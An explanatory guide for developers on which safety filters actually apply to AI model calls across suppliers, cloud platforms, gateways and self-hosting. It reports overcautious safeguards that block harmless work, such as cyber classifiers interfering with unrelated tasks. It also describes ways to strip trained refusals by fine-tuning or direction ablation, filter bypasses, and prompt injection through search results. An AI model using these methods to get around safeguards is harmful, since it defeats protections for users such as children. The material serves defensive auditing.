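The change from "Block none" to "Off" also affects safety ratings. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a newer Firebase page from October 26, 2026, "Block none" still produces ratings that an app can use for its own moderation, while "Off" produces none. The page explains both settings but doesn't give a default, so someone who reads only this page won't learn what happens if they leave a filter unset.

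Google's sample code could mislead a hurried engineer because it switches on only the hate speech filter and leaves every other category at its default. If the homework company copies the code, its app will have no filter for dangerous content, the category most relevant to bleach. Switching that filter on would help, but it rates how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. A chemistry answer that looks like ordinary homework might get a low rating even if following it could injure somebody.

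Some protections stay on no matter what the developer chooses. The Gemini API always blocks certain core harms, including content that endangers children. The newer Firebase page also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and describes a separate filter for sensitive personal data such as financial account numbers. An engineer can put these protections on the automatic list but should name each one, because a colleague could easily take a true but general entry, such as "Gemini has built-in protections", to include harassment.

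### Anthropic

Anthropic's safeguards vary by model, and the list of models with blocking classifiers has grown quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's developer guide to refusals listed only Claude Fable 5. By November 24, *Refusals and fallback* listed six models: Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Their classifiers can decline requests about cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, or the model's private reasoning. They also have a general category for other parts of Anthropic's usage policy. That category might catch some dangerous answers to students, but the guide doesn't specify its topics.

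The November list omits Fable 5.2, which had come out two weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on that model, so the guide was probably out of date. Other Anthropic pages describe safeguards on models outside the list. *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers can interrupt streamed API answers from Claude 4 models onward. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, from July 2026, describes default blocks on requests such as writing ransomware. An engineer who reads only the refusals guide could miss safeguards that are running.

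Switching models to avoid unwanted refusals can also change the safeguards. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Sonnet 4, which had different usage restrictions. This advice is reasonable when harmless requests keep failing, but a team that follows it should also update its list of safeguards.

Two parts of the same company can also have different safeguards on the same model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (December 2, 2026) lets approved security professionals work with fewer cyber blocks. For API customers, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to a particular workspace, which cannot be the default one. An engineer who tests the homework helper from a security team's workspace may therefore see answers that Anthropic would block for students. A security team may also think approval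 has lifted the blocks when nobody has assigned the access.

The active safety controls can also depend on where the model is accessed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (October 16, 2026), an updated biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on August 6 and was due to reach several cloud services later.

According to the same article, Anthropic's apps switch to an Opus model automatically after a block by default, but API customers have to set up the switch themselves. If they haven't, a request that Anthropic blocks at the outset returns a technically successful response with no answer in it. A developer who knows only the app may be unprepared for this. API users face no less blocking than app users, but they get less help after a block.

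The article also explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including web search results and files. If they work the same way over the API, they would check the search results that bypass the homework company's gateway, but only for the harms they are designed to detect. For broader moderation of prompts, the company would still have to ask Anthropic to enable the additional filters that its engineer wrongly listed as active. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* describes safety as a shared responsibility and Anthropic's own features as "not failsafe".

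### Comparing the app with the API

Journalists noticed differences between apps and APIs well before these pages appeared. In 2024, Proof News asked Claude through the API whether climate change was a hoax. The model declined to take a view and claimed there were reasonable arguments on several sides, while Anthropic's chatbot firmly rejected the idea. The API answer was more evasive, so a product with fewer added safeguards does not always give franker answers.

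Anthropic and Meta had told Proof News that the election safeguards in their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. This is stronger evidence than the climate answers because the companies themselves described where the safeguards ran. A Google spokesperson said the company built guardrails for both its consumer app and its API, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral did not answer questions about the controls on each. The examples are old, and Proof News found that one answer changed when Anthropic updated the model while the story was being reported.

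Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Dual Standards*. They wrote 100 short questions and opinions, 20 in each of five groups: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive subjects such as drugs and violence. During one week in October 2025, they sent each one to both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the web app, and collected 400 responses.

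Two of the authors jointly decided which of the two answers to each statement was more moderated. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparisons separately. The judges could also decide that both answers were equally moderated or that neither was moderated. An answer could count as moderated without being a refusal. For a question about depictions of the prophet, for example, the Gemini API gave a detailed history, while the web app added prominent warnings about religious sensitivities.

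The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, that received each verdict:

| Model | Judge | Web more moderated | API more moderated | Both equally | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 51 | 39 |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 66 | 7 |
| Gemini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 39 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | Human annotators | 3 | 1 | 57 | 39 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 56 | 13 |
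| ChatGPT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The GPT-4o figures are 18% for both Gemini and ChatGPT on the web, and 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the API. They are the shares of pairs in which GPT-4o rated one answer as more moderated than the other, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shares of responses that were moderated. GPT-4o rated most pairs as equally moderated.

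All three judges found more moderation on the web, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. If the two interfaces were the same, each pair with a difference would be equally likely to favour either one. GPT-4o's split on the Gemini pairs was 18 to 9, and chance would then produce one at least that uneven about 12% of the time. For its 18 to 13 split on the ChatGPT pairs, the figure is about 47%. The human counts are too small to show much. Only Claude's verdicts are far outside what chance would produce, but Claude agreed with the humans on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

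Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For verdicts on moderation, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 across the pairs of judges. Many of the sharpest disagreements were about whether a warning attached to a full answer counted as moderation. The humans reached their verdicts together, so the study did not measure how often two people would agree when judging independently.

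The researchers also ran a separate classifier that labelled each response by itself. It marked more ChatGPT responses as moderated on the web (86%) than through the API (26%), but the reverse was true for Gemini (78% on the web and 89% through the API). The Gemini result conflicts with the paper's claim of a consistent pattern, but it is hidden in the combined figures of 82% on the web and 58% through the API, which seem to support the main finding.

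Even if the gap is real, the study cannot show which layer caused it. The web apps may add their own system prompts, filters or model settings. The researchers also put the same introductory instruction before each statement, but sent it as a system prompt through the API and as part of the user's message in the web app. Gemini's API answers were 34% longer than its web answers, while ChatGPT's web answers were 98% longer than its API answers. This suggests that the interfaces differed in more than an added filter.

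Lipphardt and colleagues collected one answer per statement from each interface. A model can give different answers to the same question, so without repeated answers the results cannot show how much of the gap came from this variation. The researchers acknowledge that they had no harmless statements for comparison and could not see the systems' internal workings. They tested two models, only in English.

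The study is still a good reason not to assume from tests of the app that the API behaves the same way, but it doesn't show that the API is unfiltered. The researchers wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as another judge, but it blocked every attempt to assess moderation through the API, citing safety. Something stopped those requests even though Google's documentation that autumn gave "Block none" as the default for newer stable models.

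### The dispute over default filtering

Developers have good reasons to want lighter defaults. A filter that suits a children's app can ruin the dialogue in a violent video game, an example Google itself gives. When Google stopped applying the Gemini filters by default in 2024, the software developer Simon Willison called it "a welcome change". The homework company might also want lighter filters if the defaults blocked a history lesson on genocide or a biology lesson on reproduction.

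Default filters can also interfere with work outside the subject they cover. Like their predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to cyber safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the original safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

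Google's argument based on the model's own safety has some merit. If a filter mostly catches requests that the model would refuse anyway, it adds little protection and still blocks some harmless ones. But the filter is meant for cases where the model fails to refuse, and Google's settings guide gives no figures for how many harmful answers the filters would stop in those cases. Developers therefore cannot judge from the guide how much protection they are giving up.

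Critics of lighter defaults doubt that developers know enough to make the choice. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, told Proof News that suppliers should at least specify which guardrails they apply and which they leave to developers. Otherwise, he said, people building on the models are "essentially in the dark". Kevin Wu of Stanford pointed out that suppliers often don't treat quality control for safety as part of the service, although developers might reasonably expect it. Proof News added that small companies may be unable to retest their products after every update.

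Developers also notice mistakes more easily when a filter is on. If a Gemini filter blocks a harmless lesson, the developer receives an error and can look for the cause, whereas a missing filter produces no error. This is a reason to turn adjustable filters on by default for new customers and let them turn the filters off. That default may frustrate developers who know what they are doing, and others may assume the filters cover more than they do.

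The argument that developers know their users is much weaker for biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The developer may be the person seeking help with the attack, and most of the victims would not be the developer's users. Suppliers therefore have good reason to keep checks for these harms switched on, even if the customer wants them off. For swearing or fictional violence, the developer's judgement deserves more weight.

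A supplier could also set no default for the adjustable filters. Its API could reject requests until the developer had chosen a threshold for every category, even if the choice was "off". Some people would copy the thresholds from the sample code without reading them, but the settings would still appear in the product's own code, where a colleague could find them, and a change of model could not silently replace them with new defaults.

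## Checking what the hosting platform adds or leaves out

Many developers use a model through another company's hosting platform, so the model supplier's documentation covers only some of the safeguards on their requests. A platform can add its own content filter, or offer one that does nothing until the developer applies it. The homework company could run the same Claude model on three large clouds and have different safeguards on each.

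The engineer can check the platform in this order:

1. Who runs inference, the computation that turns a request into an answer?
2. Whose content filter applies to this model?
3. Which model types and endpoints does the filter exempt?
4. Can the customer switch the filter off or weaken it?
5. Does the filter fail open?

The operator comes first because the platform's standard filter often covers only the models that the platform runs itself. The table gives the position on several platforms:

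| Model and platform | Who runs inference | Platform's own filter | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | On by default | Only with Microsoft's approval |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | None built in | Nothing to switch off |
| Model on Amazon Bedrock, main endpoint | Amazon | Only if the customer sets one up | Yes |
| Model on Amazon Bedrock, second endpoint | Amazon | Not supported | Nothing to switch off |
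| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Fixed filters on, adjustable filters off | Adjustable filters only |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Check of uploaded images for child abuse material | No setting documented |
| Open-weight text model on Fireworks | Fireworks | None | Nothing to switch off |

### Who runs the model on Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where customers deploy AI models. They log in and pay through Azure whichever model they choose. But Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic runs it for Claude, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

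The names of the hosting options make it easy to miss who operates the service. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed two options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the service under both, and the names only indicate whose machines it uses. Some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, run only on Anthropic's machines.

The hosting arrangement has also changed. In April, Meyer (2026, *Clarification Need*) asked on Microsoft's support forum what data Anthropic kept, and a moderator replied that Anthropic ran Claude on its own infrastructure. Two months later, Microsoft announced hosting on Azure. Anyone still relying on the April reply would be right about who operates Claude but could be wrong about where it runs.

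Foundry customers can give each deployment any name, and the app's code passes that name in the "model" field, so the field doesn't prove which model is running. The engineer has to open the deployment in the portal to see which model and hosting option it uses.

### Whose filter applies to Claude

Microsoft's guardrail system covers the models that Microsoft itself sells through Azure, except audio models such as Whisper. Claude is not one of the models Microsoft itself sells. Microsoft lists it among models from partners and classes it as a "Non-Microsoft Product".

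On June 9, 2026, Microsoft stated that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude at deployment and told customers to configure content safety themselves. The homework company could do this by sending each question and answer to Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's separate classification service. The company's own code would then have to withhold anything the service flagged.

Microsoft gave that advice shortly before it made Claude generally available, so the engineer should check whether it still holds. In the launch announcement, Microsoft described Foundry's control software as "even blocking responses that violate rules before they reach users". That sentence is about agents, though readers could easily think it also applies to ordinary calls to Claude. Microsoft's guardrails cover only agents built in its own Agent Service, where an agent's guardrail replaces the model's.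 The announcement doesn't mention a default filter on ordinary calls to Claude, so the homework company should assume there is none until Microsoft documents one.

Anthropic's own safeguards run on Foundry. Fable 5 has classifiers there that can refuse a request, and Anthropic's safety systems flag content for review even when the model runs on Azure's machines. But Anthropic aims many of its classifiers at severe harms. For example, it designed the API filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop extended work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says these filters are not intended to block educational content, so a question about a model volcano would probably pass.

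If the company chose an OpenAI model instead, it would get Microsoft's default filter, which might not catch the question either. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The violence category includes weapons, and the self-harm category covers people who hurt themselves on purpose, so a student who makes chlorine gas by accident doesn't clearly fit either.

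By default, Microsoft blocks text of medium or high severity but allows low-severity text. Any customer can choose a stricter setting that blocks low-severity text too, and a company whose users are thirteen has good reason to do so.

### Models and endpoints that Azure's filter skips

If the homework helper accepts spoken questions, Whisper might transcribe them before another model answers. Azure doesn't filter what goes into or comes out of Whisper. Azure's filter checks the transcript if the app sends it to an OpenAI model on Azure, but not if the app sends it to Claude or just displays it to classmates.

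For two vision models in Meta's Llama 3.2 family, Azure's filters check the text of prompts and answers but not images. If a student photographed a page of dangerous instructions and asked the model to explain it, the filters would check only the typed question and the answer.

Older deployments can lose their filter because of the API they use. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* covers serverless deployments, in which Microsoft manages the machines and the customer calls an endpoint. Language models deployed this way have a filter by default, but only for calls through the Model Inference API. With any other API, the filter is not enabled and the developer has to add one. A team could therefore lose the filter by switching to a different client library, without changing a safety setting.

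The classic documentation applies only to the older Foundry portal. It also exempts embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, and time-series forecasting models. These exemptions are less worrying because neither kind of model writes answers.

The default settings for text models also check for jailbreaks, but only in prompts. Microsoft's separate check for hostile instructions inside documents, which it calls indirect attacks, is not included in the defaults. It requires the developer to mark where each document begins and ends in the prompt. The homework helper needs this check because it adds web pages from search results to the model's context. Someone who sees "prompt attacks" enabled in the portal could easily think it covers those pages.

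How well the filters work can also depend on the language. In November 2025, Microsoft listed eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, in which it had trained and tested the four main text filters. The filters work in many others, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary. A team running a homework helper in Polish would have active filters but know little about how well they work.

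### Who can switch Azure's filter off

For OpenAI models on Azure, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to set it to label content without blocking it. In December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers" and was not taking on new ones. An ordinary company therefore probably has the filter on. Its staff can still weaken the filter by choosing to block only high-severity content, so the engineer has to check the threshold.

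The rule is much looser for classic serverless deployments, where the customer can disable the filter when deploying a language model or later with a switch on the deployment's details page. A colleague may have switched it off to investigate a false positive and forgotten to switch it back on. Both kinds of deployment are in Foundry, so the engineer needs to know which kind the app uses before relying on Microsoft's approval rule.

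### What happens when Azure's filter fails

Azure's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, Microsoft says, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response still has the usual codes for success (200) and for a finished answer. The only sign that filtering failed is an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered".

Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, but an app can work for years without doing so. In Microsoft's example, the response contains no moderation details when an answer passes the filter. Code that looks in the wrong place for the error will therefore find nothing and treat an unchecked answer as safe.

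The field that holds the error is named "content_filter_result" in the November 2025 documentation and "content_filter_results" in the April 2026 version. A developer who copied the name from one version could miss an error returned under the other. The homework company can have its code accept both names. The company can't cause an outage at Microsoft to test this, but it can feed its code a copy of the documented error response and see whether the app withholds the answer.

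The app can fail closed only if it holds back the text, including any streamed segments, until it has checked the response.

Microsoft's choice is defensible because it lets developers decide whether to show an unchecked answer, which they couldn't do if Microsoft withheld it. A children's app can withhold the answer, while an internal tool for chemists can show it. But this helps only developers who know they have the choice, and the default harms those who don't. Microsoft could serve both groups by letting customers set the behaviour for each deployment.

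Microsoft's overview doesn't give a failure rate. If the homework helper answers 100,000 questions a day and the filter fails on one in 10,000, ten unchecked answers would reach students each day. Few of them would be harmful, so the company might never notice. During a longer outage, though, every answer would go unchecked while the app appeared to work normally.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers create their own guardrails there and can apply them in two ways.

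The first way to apply a guardrail is to name it in each call. The sample code in AWS's *Inference using Chat Completions API* does this with two headers (extra fields sent with the request), one for the guardrail's identifier and one for its version. Creating a guardrail in the console doesn't add these headers to the app's code. If one of the homework helper's two model calls lacks them, that call has no guardrail unless an administrator has enforced one.

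The second way is enforcement, which became generally available in April 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator can apply a guardrail automatically to a whole account or organisation, so developers don't have to name it in each call. If an account guardrail, an organisation guardrail and one named in the call all apply, Bedrock runs all three and applies the strictest setting.

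Enforcement can still leave gaps, because administrators can exclude particular models. They also have to set up account enforcement separately in each region (AWS's term for a group of data centres), according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). If the homework company moves its traffic to a second region during an outage, its guardrail may not apply there.

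Developers can also narrow what an enforced guardrail checks by tagging the parts of a Bedrock prompt that need checking. If the administrator has set enforcement to "honor" these tags, untagged text can go unchecked. This is useful for fixed text that the company has already reviewed. But in the homework helper, a developer who tagged only the student's question would exclude from the check any web pages the search tool found. AWS recommends "ignore" to prevent this, although its sample policy uses "honor".

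Some endpoints don't support guardrails. Bedrock has two endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and in August 2026 AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* listed guardrails as available only on bedrock-runtime. Both use the same inference engine and cost the same for a given model. Developers can move code written for OpenAI's API to either one by changing the address and the key.

A team might choose bedrock-mantle for its built-in web search, which bedrock-runtime lacks, or because some models are available only there. If the homework company replaced its own search tool with the built-in one, it would move its search calls to an endpoint without guardrails. One app can use both endpoints, so a test through bedrock-runtime would not reveal that the search calls lack guardrails.

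AWS says enforcement covers every model invocation, but the engineer shouldn't assume this includes bedrock-mantle. The calls AWS suggests for testing enforcement, such as InvokeModel and Converse, work only on bedrock-runtime.

Even when Amazon Bedrock guardrails are working, they do not check "reasoning content blocks", the intermediate reasoning that some models return along with an answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A homework app might show students this reasoning to help them learn, and that text would be unfiltered.

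Bedrock handles some configuration mistakes more strictly than Azure handles an outage. If an organisation's policy contains a malformed guardrail identifier, all Bedrock calls across the target organisation fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. Enforcing a guardrail on a model that doesn't support one also produces an error. These mistakes are hard to overlook, but they don't show what Bedrock does when a valid guardrail times out, so the homework company should ask AWS about that case.

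Bedrock also gives better evidence that a filter ran. When an enforced guardrail checks a call, the response includes information about the guardrail and its assessment. An engineer can send a harmless question and look for this information, rather than work out whether a refusal came from the model or the filter.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's adjustable filters do not apply to Claude; Google's *Safety and content filters* covers only Gemini's text models. For Claude, Google adds one classifier, which checks the images in a request for suspected child sexual abuse material. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this classifier doesn't check Claude's answers and is separate from Anthropic's filters.

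This classifier could matter to the homework company if students upload photos. Anthropic describes matching images against known abuse material as something it does in its first-party products. On Google Cloud, the company would get an image check that it shouldn't assume it has when it calls Claude elsewhere. Google wouldn't help it with the vinegar question.

The Gemini API and Google Cloud can filter the same Gemini model differently. The Gemini API's filters, described in the previous section, rate only how likely an answer is to be unsafe. By default, Google Cloud's API also scores how severe the harm would be, and blocks an answer if either score reaches the threshold. Google Cloud could therefore block an answer about bleach because the harm would be severe, even if the Gemini API let it through.

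The settings in Google Cloud's web console use only the likelihood score, so a test there may give different results from the API. As with the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for newer models, so they block nothing until someone switches them on. Google Cloud's fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information stay on.

Moving between platforms can also break a company's monitoring. Azure returns status code 400, an error, when its filter blocks a prompt. Google Cloud returns 200, the code for success, when its image classifier blocks a request to Claude. Foundry also returns 200 when Fable 5's classifiers refuse a request. If a company moved from an OpenAI model on Azure to Claude, a dashboard that counts error codes would show almost no blocked requests. The team might conclude that the filters had stopped working or that users were sending fewer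 prohibited requests.

### Open-weight models

Differences between hosts are clearest with open-weight models, because several companies can serve the same files. Azure filters the text of prompts and answers for the Llama 3.2 vision models by default. Fireworks, which also hosts Llama models, says it adds no filtering beyond what the developer built in during training.

Fireworks hasn't added a safety filter to its text generation models, and it states this in a help page called *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* The page answers "No" because there is no filter to disable, and the safety features it refers to are refusals trained into the models. A hurried reader could take the "No" to mean that a permanent filter is running.

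The same applies when the homework company runs a model on its own servers. The company gets the refusals trained into the model but not the developer's classifiers, abuse monitoring or ability to suspend accounts, so a good safety record in the developer's app may not carry over.

The company can add a separate filter such as Llama Guard, a model Meta publishes to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Downloading Llama doesn't install Llama Guard, and running Llama Guard doesn't block anything by itself, because it only returns a label. The company's code has to send it both the prompt and the answer, block whatever it labels unsafe, and handle cases where it doesn't respond.

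### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The homework company might fine-tune a model on thousands of good tutoring conversations so that it gives hints before answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the trained refusals, and it can weaken those refusals even if every example is harmless.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any harmful instruction. This took ten harmful examples and cost less than 20 cents. When they fine-tuned models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, the share of harmful test requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model.

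Some of the same researchers proposed a reason in 2024, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model usually goes on to refuse if it begins with "I can't help" and to comply if it begins with "Sure". Fine-tuning on helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, so it can undo much of the refusal training without teaching the model anything harmful.

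Newer models have the same weakness. In 2026, Microsoft researchers described GRP-Obliteration, a method that needs only one training prompt. The prompt they used asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model wrote several answers, a second model scored them by how fully they complied, and training reinforced the highest-scoring answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 93% on a test with 44 categories of harm, most of them unrelated to fake news.

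This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't predict the effect of training on tutoring conversations, but it does show how little training is needed to remove refusals on many subjects at once. Refusals can also be removed without further training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity, and that erasing that direction suppressed refusals.

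People share models altered in these ways under names similar to the original, so the company should compare its files with the original developer's published checksums. It should also repeat every refusal test after its own fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but did not fully prevent it. A separate filter is more useful here because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter's weights.

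### Exposed servers

A self-hosted filter protects only the requests that pass through it. Suppose the homework company's app calls the filter and then a model server. If the server also accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds its address can send requests to the model without going through the filter. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to other machines.

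In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that they had scanned for such servers over 293 days and found about 175,000 different Ollama hosts open to the internet, in 130 countries. At least 201 of them used standard prompt templates intended to remove the model's safety behaviour.

The total includes every host seen during the period, so fewer were open at any one time, and the scan may have counted some more than once because their addresses changed. It also doesn't show how many owners believed their model was private or filtered. But the homework company can easily check its own server by trying to reach it from a computer outside its network.

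### When a host serves a different model

All these checks assume the host serves the model it names. If the host uses another model or a compressed copy, trained refusals may differ and the company's earlier tests may no longer apply.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested this in 2024 for four Llama models. They sent the same prompts to commercial APIs and to their own copies of the published weights, then compared the two sets of answers with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

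MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are answers from the API, y and y′ are answers from the reference copy, and k measures how similar two answers are. E is the average over many answers. The result is zero if the API gives each answer as often as the reference copy does. It is above zero if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. A statistical test then shows whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

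Of the 31 endpoints tested, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the reference. The test alone can't identify the cause, so this doesn't show that the hosts were cheating. A host may compress the weights to save memory or use different settings when choosing words. The test also didn't measure whether the altered versions were less safe.

Unofficial resellers appear to be riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study, audited services that claim to sell access to well-known commercial models. Tests to identify the underlying model failed to confirm the advertised one about 46% of the time, and the services' safety behaviour was unpredictable. A developer using such a reseller could be relying on the advertised model's refusals while a different model handles the requests.

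Customers can also set up model substitution themselves. Foundry offers a router that chooses a Claude model for each query, which Microsoft says can halve the cost. Anthropic's classifiers differ from model to model, so two students who ask similar questions could get different safeguards. The homework company should record which model answered each request, or test every model the router can choose.

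## Checking gateways, agent frameworks and tools

A filter that works when an engineer calls the model directly can stop working when the request goes through other software. A gateway may drop the setting that turns the filter on, or an agent framework may check the student's question and the final answer but not the steps in between. So the engineer has to follow the request through each piece of software, starting with the gateway.

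### Settings lost between API formats

Many gateways let developers write code for one supplier's API and send the requests to another supplier's model. The gateway rewrites each request in the other supplier's format. If that format has no equivalent for a setting, the gateway can return an error or leave the setting out.

Anthropic offers a translation layer of this kind, which accepts requests written for OpenAI's software and passes them to Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer silently ignores most fields it doesn't support, including "user", which OpenAI customers have used to identify the person behind a request. If the homework company relies on this field to tell students apart, it will get no error to warn it that Anthropic isn't receiving the identifiers.

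Answers lose information too. OpenAI's format has a separate field for refusals, but Anthropic's layer always leaves it empty. A dashboard that counts refusals from this field would show none, however often Claude refused.

The layer also moves every system message to the top of the conversation. If the homework company's code adds a system message with a caution right after a worrying question, Claude receives the caution at the top instead of next to the question.

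Audio and file inputs do produce an error, so a developer will notice that they don't work. Anthropic presents the layer as a way to test Claude with few code changes. A company that keeps using it in a live product should go through the list of ignored fields.

The Bifrost gateway silently drops headers it doesn't recognise when it sends requests to several cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, because those headers could cause errors there. A company that specifies its Bedrock guardrail in two headers should therefore check that both are still present in requests leaving the gateway.

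### Gateway filters that run on only some requests

Administrators of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, list filters in a configuration file, but a listed filter doesn't necessarily run. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the "default_on" setting, which applies a filter to every request, is optional. Without it, the filter runs only when something else selects it, such as the request itself or the settings for a particular API key. A reviewer who reads only the list could approve a filter that no request uses.

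The key's settings can also be wrong. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has rejected unknown filter names when someone adds them to a key. But if someone later deletes a filter, the key can still list it, and later edits to the key still succeed.

Administrators can also set a filter to "logging_only", which makes it record the requests it would have blocked but let them all through. LiteLLM's monitoring screen counts these detections, so a manager could see hundreds of them and assume that the gateway had blocked the requests.

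A correctly configured filter may still not run. LiteLLM lets administrators attach a filter to one model, and until March 2026 such a filter checked the model's streamed answers but not its non-streamed ones. michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, traced the fault to the list of filters that LiteLLM compiles for each request. The code for streamed answers added the model's filters to this list, but the code for non-streamed answers didn't, so LiteLLM skipped those filters without reporting an error.

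An earlier fix had covered only input checks. The filter worked when streaming was on or when a request named it explicitly, so an engineer who tested it under either condition would have seen it block harmful answers while the live product sent its ordinary answers unchecked.

A second LiteLLM fault was harder to notice because the filter did run, so a log of which filters had run would have looked normal. Bedrock's guardrails can apply different rules to a user's input and a model's output. According to shivamrawat1, the contributor who proposed a fix, LiteLLM labelled the model's output as input when it sent ordinary answers to Bedrock. Rules that applied only to output, such as a block on personal names, therefore had no effect.

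Filters in the same gateway can also fail in opposite ways. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a filter that fails open by default, while LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes one that fails closed. The homework company has to record each filter's failure behaviour separately, because a single entry for the gateway could be wrong for some filters.

LiteLLM's response headers name the filters it applied. Developers can also request a fuller record in the response, except when the answer is streamed. This record is an empty list if no filter ran. LiteLLM can also return a mock answer without calling the model, so engineers testing a filter can't mistake the model's trained refusal for the filter's work.

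None of this helps with requests that never reach the gateway. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM* warns customers that its filter can't check traffic sent directly to a model provider. At the homework company, an old script that still holds the supplier's API key could bypass the gateway in this way. If only the gateway holds the supplier's keys, other code has to go through the gateway.

### Streamed answers

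When an app shows answers word by word, the gateway has to delay the text for checking or let it through unchecked.

LiteLLM's default for when to check a streamed answer depends on the filter. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a filter that a company writes itself normally checks the answer after the user has received all of it, so it can record a violation but can't block the text. For built-in filters such as Bedrock's, LiteLLM holds back the whole answer until the check finishes. A company that replaces a built-in filter with its own, perhaps to improve accuracy on school subjects, could therefore end up only logging violations that were previously blocked.

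Portkey, another gateway, only reports the results of output checks on streamed answers and leaves any action to the customer's app. The app doesn't receive those results unless the developer turns off a compatibility setting that is on by default. A company could configure an output filter, keep the default setting and get neither a block nor a warning in its app.

A gateway can also check the answer in pieces. In *Beyond Simple Forwarding* (spacewander), a developer describes holding recent text in a buffer, checking it, and releasing all but the last few characters. The gateway keeps those for the next check in case a harmful phrase continues into the next piece. This reduces the wait, but it works only if harmful content is confined to a short stretch of text. An answer that recommends vinegar in its first paragraph and bleach in its fifth could pass every check.

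### Filters that check only part of a conversation

According to a post by spacewander, which doesn't name the products, some gateways check only the latest message by default, and a few can't check earlier ones at all. For example, a student might ask about mixing bleach with vinegar and then write, "How much of each?" The model receives both messages, but a filter that receives only the second has no basis for blocking it.

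Checking everything can also block harmless requests. According to LiteLLM, some desktop programs send a long system prompt with every request, which can trigger a strict filter for prompt attacks even when the user's text is harmless. LiteLLM therefore lets administrators exclude system messages from the check. A similar setting excludes tool results, and an experimental one limits Bedrock's filter to the latest message.

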